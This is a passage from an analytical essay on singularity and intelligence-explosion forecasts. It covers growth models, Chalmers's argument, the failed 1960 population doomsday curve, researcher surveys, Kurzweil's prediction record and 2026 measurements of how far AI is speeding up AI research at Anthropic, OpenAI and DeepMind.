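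Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the sentence without the condition. Good thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's AI systems.

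### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge first argued for a coming singularity in a 1983 magazine article. According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain of the event than of the technical process that would cause it, which he thought nobody could yet predict. In 1993 he listed four possible routes. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large computer networks and their users might do so together. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes strengthens the argument because it doesn't depend on any single one, but the first three are not independent, since they all depend largely on better hardware. Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005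 or after 2030.

Vinge also thought nobody would prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that bans one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument resembles Dafoe's about competition between societies, and it too weakens if rivals can agree on limits. Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will, but he also called people "the initiators" and thought they could influence the conditions in which it starts. His view was therefore close to strong determinism about the arrival of superhuman intelligence and to weak determinism about its results.

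Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, in which case the computers of the time might have been ten billion times too weak. If so, Vinge expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Machines would be powerful, but there would be no runaway improvement. He also distinguished faster thinking from better thinking, with the example that a dog's mind running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

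Ray Kurzweil generalized the hardware trend into what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as it approaches its limits. But another technology takes over before progress stops. Computing moved from electrical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, and then to integrated circuits. As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil holds that a chain of such S-curves, each steeper than the last, produces exponential growth overall.

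Kurzweil extends the law back to the Big Bang, placing the first chemical structures, living things, brains and human tools on one curve. He expects the singularity in the mid-2040s. He calls it humanity's destiny, which is one reason critics compare his view to religion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a weaker claim. Fisher and Severini quote him as requiring that technological progress continue and that superintelligence be feasible, both of which he considers likely but not certain.

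### Growth that reaches infinity

Whether progress merely speeds up or reaches a singular point depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. A simple equation expresses this:

dA/dt = cA^φ

Here *A* is the capability of the best machines, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and *c* is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly present capability contributes to further growth. If φ is 0, capability makes no difference and *A* rises by the same amount every year. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises, though *A* keeps growing. If φ is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate keeps rising and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date.

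If *A* starts at 1, the solution for φ = 1 is A = e^(ct). For every other value of φ it is:

A = [1 + (1 − φ)ct]^(1/(1−φ))

The table uses *c* = 0.05, so that capability grows at 5% a year at the start in every case.

| Years from the start | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With φ = 2, capability takes ten years to double, and by year 19 it is growing at 100% a year. With φ = 0.5, growth by year 20 has slowed from 5% to about 3.3% a year.

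For φ above 1, *A* becomes infinite after 1/(c(φ − 1)) years. This is 20 years if φ is 2 but 200 years if φ is 1.1, so a small error in estimating φ can move the date by generations. After the first 20 years, *A* is 2.87 if φ is 1.1, against 2.72 for an exponential, so someone with imperfect measurements could easily mistake a curve that has a singular point for one that does not, or the reverse.

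An exponential has no singular point, although at any date its past looks flat and its future looks steep. The year of the "knee", where the curve seems to turn upwards, depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil also argues that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising exponentially, but even a curve such as e^(e^t) is finite at every date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he arrived at 2045 by choosing a threshold, estimating that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Such an increase might well transform human life, but the curve itself does not show that it would.

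An equation with φ above 1 must stop holding before its singular date, and it doesn't show how high *A* will be when that happens. Capability might level off just above the human range or far beyond it.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in steps so that opponents could see what they had to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. An AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

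1. People will create AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence within centuries. Each premise applies only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision not to build AI+. Unlike Vinge, Chalmers does not claim that superintelligence is inevitable, because he leaves open whether people will prevent it.

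Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. Chalmers also argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. However, he thought that software was the main obstacle and that extending hardware trends was a poor guide, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years.

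The second premise depends on how people create AI. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method to produce cleverer children. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since even a perfect simulation of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers calls a method that can be improved in this way an extendible method, and thinks that people who reach AI by another route will probably find an extendible one soon afterwards.

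The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is the most doubtful part of the argument. Suppose a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer and the sequence never ends, yet the total gain is only about 21%. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. In an analysis of what he calls "cognitive reinvestment", the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that many writers have questioned it and treats the rate of return as an open problem.

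Chalmers treats speed separately from intelligence. If machines that design processors run on the processors they design, each improvement also shortens the wait for the next. Suppose the machines' speed, *A*, grows exponentially in their own working time, at a rate of cA per working year, where c is a constant. If they fit *A* years of work into one calendar year, their speed grows at cA × A, or cA², per calendar year, which is the growth equation with φ = 2. The researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. Chalmers accepts that physical laws would stop the process before speed became infinite, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. However, this speed explosion requires machines that can already do the whole design job, because speeding up a mind that can't do it, such as the dog in Vinge's example, would not make it able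 to.

Another difficulty is that intelligence may not be a single, measurable thing. Even if it is, the choice of scale matters, because growth by a constant percentage on one scale is growth by a constant amount on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need intelligence, only an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The conclusion is then narrower, since an explosion in programming ability might bring an explosion in science but do much less for wisdom or happiness.

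### The population forecast for 2026

In November 1960, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois used the same mathematics to forecast world population. *Doomsday* (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Their starting point was that crowding usually slows the growth of a population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and room, so their numbers follow an S-curve. But people communicate and cooperate, and a larger population may be better at producing food and controlling dangers. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore assumed that growth per person rises with the number of people, *N*:

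dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth equation with φ = 1 + 1/k. Their best estimate of *k* was 0.990, which makes φ about 2.01. If τ is the number of years left until the singular date, the solution is:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

On this curve, each doubling of the population takes about half the remaining time. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) calculates that the doubling time would have shrunk from about 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

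The curve fitted the data well, with a typical error of about 7%, and the estimated date had a margin of five and a half years either way. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). To check how stable the forecast was, the researchers calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the evidence of his time, and that they could now predict it to within about ten. But this test showed only that the pattern had been steady so far. The curve was already absurd when extended backward, since it put the first person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

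The forecast did well for three decades. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the actual population was slightly above the forecast in 1994. After that, it fell increasingly far below. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reported a world population of about 8.3 billion in October 2026.

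In the earlier feedback loop, more people produced more ideas, which increased the food supply and reduced deaths, so more children survived. Then the link from technology back to population broke. Technology kept improving and incomes rose, but parents stopped using the extra resources to have larger families. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, the economist Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes falling fertility to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third. Famine and lack of space, the limits people feared in 1960, did not stop the growth.

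The slowdown in population growth would not have surprised von Foerster and colleagues. Their subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and they called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half. The birth rate did fall by roughly that much, although much of the fall came from private choices and not from the laws and taxes they listed. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* as a tongue-in-cheek argument for doing something about population before it reached the planet's limits.

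The failure is a warning about AI forecasts because the mathematics was sound and the curve fit the data well. The researchers were wrong about one step in the feedback loop, and nearly 2,000 years of data contained no sign that it would fail. Someone who predicts a singularity from a growth curve has to show that every step will keep working. More capable AI must bring in the money, chips and electricity for the next system, and people must keep choosing to use them to build it.

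In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection to recent work on AI risk. He cites a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity. Ishizaki and Sugiyama acknowledge that they assume no outside disruption except limited resources. Jedlička considers this unrealistic because people notice what is happening to them and organise against it. Chalmers's argument excludes such resistance by assuming there are no defeaters. This assumption makes the argument valid but doesn't show how likely anyone is to intervene.

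Growth might speed up again if AI could replace the broken link. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the old singularity was cancelled when population growth slowed, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while a company can copy software in minutes. If AI can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many children people want.

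### S-curves against exponentials

The physicist Theodore Modis objects to the exponential curve itself. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that exponential growth in the real world is the early part of an S-curve and that Kurzweil mistakes the beginning for the whole. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K)

*K* is the ceiling. While *A* is far below it, the part in brackets is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, growth falls towards zero. If *A* starts at 1, *r* is 0.05 and the ceiling is 100, then *A* is 2.67 after 20 years, compared with 2.72 for an exponential, so two decades of data may show almost no sign of the ceiling. After 100 years the logistic curve has reached 60 and the exponential 148.

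They also give little information about how high the ceiling is, which is a problem for Modis as well. In *The End of the Internet Rush* (2005), Modis fitted S-curves to the number of internet users and concluded that the period of rapid growth was over. About a billion people were online at the time. By 2025 about six billion were, largely because cheap smartphones reached people who had never owned a computer. Modis was right about the curve's shape, since the number of users cannot exceed the number of people and must eventually level off, but he put the ceiling much too low.

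The case also supports Kurzweil's reply to Modis, which is that a new technology starts another S-curve before the old one flattens. Processors are another example. Their clock speed, the number of steps they take each second, rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then almost stopped rising. Manufacturers put several processors on one chip instead, and AI developers turned to graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at once. Someone who fitted an S-curve to clock speed would have predicted clock speed correctly but missed most of the later growth in computing power.

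However, another S-curve may not begin in time. Aircraft became faster for half a century as engineers replaced piston engines with jets, and supersonic travel seemed to be the next step. Concorde entered service in 1976, but it was expensive and noisy, and it last flew in 2003. Airliners today fly about as fast as those of the 1960s. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves describes computing well so far, but aviation shows that such a chain can end while faster machines are still physically possible.

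Kurzweil's longer curve, from the Big Bang to the present, is weaker evidence than the record of computing. Its points are events that somebody judged important, and people know far more about recent events than ancient ones. A list that includes the internet and the printing press but only a few events from the whole Stone Age will show acceleration whether or not there was any. Fisher and Severini argue that many disputes over the future of AI are really disagreements about how to interpret history. The argument between Kurzweil and Modis is largely of this kind, since they agree that single technologies level off but disagree about whether history as a whole does.

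### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology or an economy by the effective number of people doing research on it. For the United States as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while the research workforce has grown by a factor of 23. Moore's law continued, but doubling the number of components on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

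This is serious evidence against the idea that progress speeds up by itself. The industry kept Moore's law going by hiring more and more researchers, even though the trend looks natural on a graph. If their number had stayed the same, the percentage growth rate would have fallen.

It is possible to put these findings into the growth equation. Bloom and colleagues model progress as:

dA/dt = αA^(1−β)S

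Here *S* is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. They estimate that β is about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the productivity of the whole American economy. If *S* is constant, φ equals 1 − β, which is 0.8 for chips and −2.1 for the economy. Both values are below 1, so a fixed human workforce produces neither lasting exponential growth nor a singularity.

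Believers in an intelligence explosion reply that the workforce will not be fixed, because AI will join it. If the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to *A*, the exponent rises by 1, to 1.8 for chips and −1.1 for the economy. Progress reaches a singular point with an exponent of 1.8, but growth still slows down with −1.1. More generally, if the number of researchers grows as A^s, progress reaches a singular point only when *s* is greater than β. An intelligence explosion can therefore occur even if research gets steadily harder, as long as the supply of artificial researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

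Neither estimate of β settles the question for AI. Chip density is only one factor in AI capability, and an economy's productivity includes work such as haircuts and house-building, which better AI may improve slowly. The calculation also assumes that artificial researchers can completely replace human ones. It still shows that both sides need to measure how quickly AI research gets harder compared with how quickly AI adds to the research workforce. Laboratories and outside evaluators began to publish figures on this in 2026.

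### Tasks that resist automation

AI might do most of a research project very quickly and still have to wait for the rest. A machine could design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors need months or years to find out whether it harms patients. A new chip design has to be manufactured, and chip factories take years to build. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) applies this point to whole economies. When people need several things that cannot easily replace one another, growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

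Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. If AI does this part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days and is about five times faster overall. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes ten days. Even an intelligence explosion would make this project only ten times faster, because the remaining ten days do not depend on intelligence.

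Even a tenfold increase would fit a century of research into a decade, which might transform society without a singularity. Researchers can also shorten the ten days by replacing some experiments with simulations, running others in parallel, or using better theory to choose which to skip. Robots may take over laboratory work. In some of the models that Aghion and colleagues examine, output becomes infinite at a finite date once machines can perform every task needed to produce new ideas.

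Advocates of rapid change often answer by citing tasks that machines now perform but people once thought safe from automation. The list of slow tasks is getting shorter, but in the 100-day project the last few tasks matter most. Once AI does its part instantly, making it cleverer saves no more time, while shortening the other ten days to one would make the project a hundred times faster than it was at the start. Software research may have few such delays, because a program can test another program in seconds. But training a large model still takes weeks and many chips, so a cleverer machine cannot test its best ideas at full scale until someone supplies the chips and electricity.

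## How singularity forecasts have fared

People who forecast a singularity usually predict that machines will match human experts, then speed up their own improvement, and finally make the economy grow explosively. Each of these predictions can come true without the next. A machine could prove theorems as well as the best mathematicians without making AI research faster, and AI research could become much faster while factories, hospitals and laws changed at their usual pace. By December 2026 there was strong evidence of expert-level machines in some fields, mixed evidence that AI was accelerating its own improvement, and almost no sign of explosive growth.

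### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates

Vinge gave a date range for his forecast, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent three decades promising success within thirty years. Platt's complaint was fair. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they still could not.

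Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and the period in which Vinge expected it runs until 2030. Today's AI systems outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of work but fall short of people at others. Among the signs Vinge expected along the way was automation of higher and higher-level jobs, which has begun in programming. He also expected "true technological unemployment", which has not occurred on a scale that would show in national statistics. He thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, so the lack of an apparent breakthrough in 2026 is weak evidence about whether one will come by 2030.

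Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. His test is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine would pass by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, and the machine must fool at least two of the judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes, so the bet is still open.

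Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 no longer looks extreme, and some forecasters now expect it sooner. But he expected engineers to develop the software largely by scanning and copying the brain, whereas today's models learned mostly from text. If the date is right, it will be better evidence for his trend in computing power than for his account of how that power would produce intelligence. His date for the singularity itself, 2045, is nineteen years away, and nothing so far can confirm it.

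### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has a longer record than most forecasters because he wrote down so many predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions about 2009 from a book he wrote in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", mostly because they were only a few years off. Together these made up 86% of the predictions. He called 17 partly correct and three wrong. In an earlier tally, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he divided the same book into 108 predictions and gave 102 of them (94%) one of the top two marks.

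Other people rated Kurzweil's predictions much lower. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine assessors rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers rated 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong still thought this was much better than chance because many of the predictions were specific, though nobody has a good way to calculate what chance would give.

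Much of the disagreement is about what the words in the forecasts mean. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as correct because people clipped music players to their blouses and carried phones in their pockets. He also counted music players and cameras as portable computers, which let him say that most portable computers had no keyboard.

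The way predictions are counted can also distort the score. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, so the forecast scored 50% although only the trivial part was right. Many of the other predictions depend on cheaper computing, so one correct assumption about Moore's law could produce dozens of correct predictions.

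Kurzweil did worse over twenty years. When 34 volunteers assessed 105 of his statements about 2019, they rated about half plainly false and about a quarter true or weakly true. They unanimously rejected five, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, such as the prediction that telephone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into the eyes. He did well on privacy, predicting that people would use strong encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

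Kurzweil's extrapolations also did poorly outside computing. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over that decade. His record is a reason to trust a forecast of what computing will cost, but much less of a reason to trust his forecasts of what people will do with it.

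### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers don't rely on one person's judgement, but their results depend heavily on who answers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016) asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040. Respondents gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of machines reaching that level and a 75% chance within thirty.

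Of the 170 people who replied, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, so they already took the idea seriously. About 65% of that group replied, compared with 29% of the hundred most-cited AI researchers and 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2040 among the conference-goers and 2050 among the most-cited researchers.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and reported the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

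| Survey | When | Replies | Share who replied | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The later surveys set a higher standard, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 does not mean that researchers became more cautious. The fall from 2060 to 2047 reflects a real change in opinion, because the question stayed the same. It happened in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

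The wording of a survey question affects the forecast about as much as the date of the survey. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines could take over every task, and the answer was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead, the answer was 2138. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Researchers who give dates 77 years apart for nearly the same event do not have a precise forecast in mind.

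Roughly five out of six people invited to the later surveys did not respond. People who worry about AI may have been keener to answer than those who find the question silly. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by revealing little about the subject beforehand. Even if everyone had responded, the results would still be biased, because people who expect AI to matter are more likely to become AI researchers. The 2023 answers are also three years old, a long time in this field.

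### Machines that match experts

Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. In 2016, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected a machine to beat the best students in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, around 2050. They expected machines to produce original, publishable mathematics on their own around 2060. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student had scored 90.

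*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months of 2026, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. The problems AI helped settle included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute-force search, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

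Sceptics who thought that machines could not do original mathematics were wrong. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians can see truths that no program can reach, and Vinge listed this among the arguments that might rule out a singularity. The 2026 proofs contradict the prediction that people drew from Penrose's argument, that only humans would be able to do the hardest mathematics. They don't settle his deeper concern, which was whether a program understands anything.

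The psychologist Gary Marcus took a more testable position in 2022. He named five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and proposed that doing three of them would count as AGI. One was to translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Companies published several of the 2026 proofs in such a form, so this prediction looks close to being proved wrong, though Marcus asked for a system that can handle any proof. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which remains undecided.

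Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a system can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Few other kinds of work can be checked this way. Success in mathematics is excellent evidence that machines can reason at an expert's level, but weaker evidence that they can run a laboratory or a company, where it can take months to learn whether a decision was right.

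### AI that speeds up AI research

To judge whether AI is accelerating its own improvement, companies can measure how much of the research AI does, how much sooner researchers finish a task with it, or how fast the resulting models improve. An intelligence explosion depends on how fast the models improve, which is also the hardest of the three to trace to a cause.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

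*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, puts agents' work in the company's research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these numbers.

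In November the company published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents fail at will come to limit the speed of the whole project.

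Companies can easily count the code they produce, but a rise in code output may not mean an equal rise in research output. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that daily code per engineer at Anthropic was over 45 times its 2024 level. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tries to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its research has become. Suppose researchers once spent half their time on code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If writing code took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, and output would at most double. A much bigger rise means either that the other work limits output less strictly than this assumes, or that engineers now produce a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. One commenter on Kwa's argument gives an example of the second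 possibility from experience, saying that his team tests more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him.

Judgement may be more important than code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than choosing what to study, so Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. A project contains hundreds of such choices, and a test of single steps does not measure how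 errors accumulate across them.

### How much faster research has become

Asking people whether AI saves them time is simple but unreliable. In 2025 METR ran an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report in February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

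The tools have improved greatly since that experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with a randomly assigned model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one change of model, although the comparison does not measure the gain over working without AI, and the task had a clear score and quick feedback.

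Speeding up individual tasks does not necessarily speed up overall progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR then examined the company with unusual access to internal information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important independent study so far.

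The economist-minded reading of that study comes from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes from it that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that METR thought AI was the main reason. He divides the feedback loop into three steps and asks how strong each one looks:

- **Better models supply more research labour.** This now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate gain in capability produced a great deal of extra labour.
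- **More labour produces more research.** Here he changed his mind only slightly. Progress sped up although growth in training compute did not, which counts against the view that extra labour is useless without faster-growing compute. But compute could still cap the gain at several times today's pace.
- **More research produces better models.** Some of the recent progress seems to have come more easily than before, which makes this step look a little stronger.

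Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". He distinguishes this from the question of when AI will be able to do all AI research. AI could reach that point soon even if progress afterwards settles at a faster but steady pace.

A rival explanation for the speed-up doesn't involve a feedback loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous author observes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have reached the same technique later. Each company doubled its pace once and then improved steadily. In the growth equation, a singular point requires the growth rate to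 keep rising, and one increase does not show that it will.

### A break in OpenAI's training data

In November 2026 OpenAI released a rare set of internal measurements that seemed to show a sharper acceleration. The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability *p* to each correct word or part of a word in a passage, and the log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*. A lower log-perplexity means better prediction.

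In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed results for 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own unpublished code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and only a few models.

The timing of the bend in the curve also suggests a more ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power it had accumulated. This would bend the curve in the same way without any help from AI systems doing research. If this explanation is right, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out, so the next few models should help show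 which explanation is correct.

Other measures do not show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of model capability stayed on trend. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long written-out reasoning, which pretraining loss does not capture. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic released his company's curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A company's models can therefore become much more useful while its loss barely changes, and the reverse may also be true.

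In October, Google DeepMind found that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the laboratory credited extra computing power and organisational investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The situation may have changed since October, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index.

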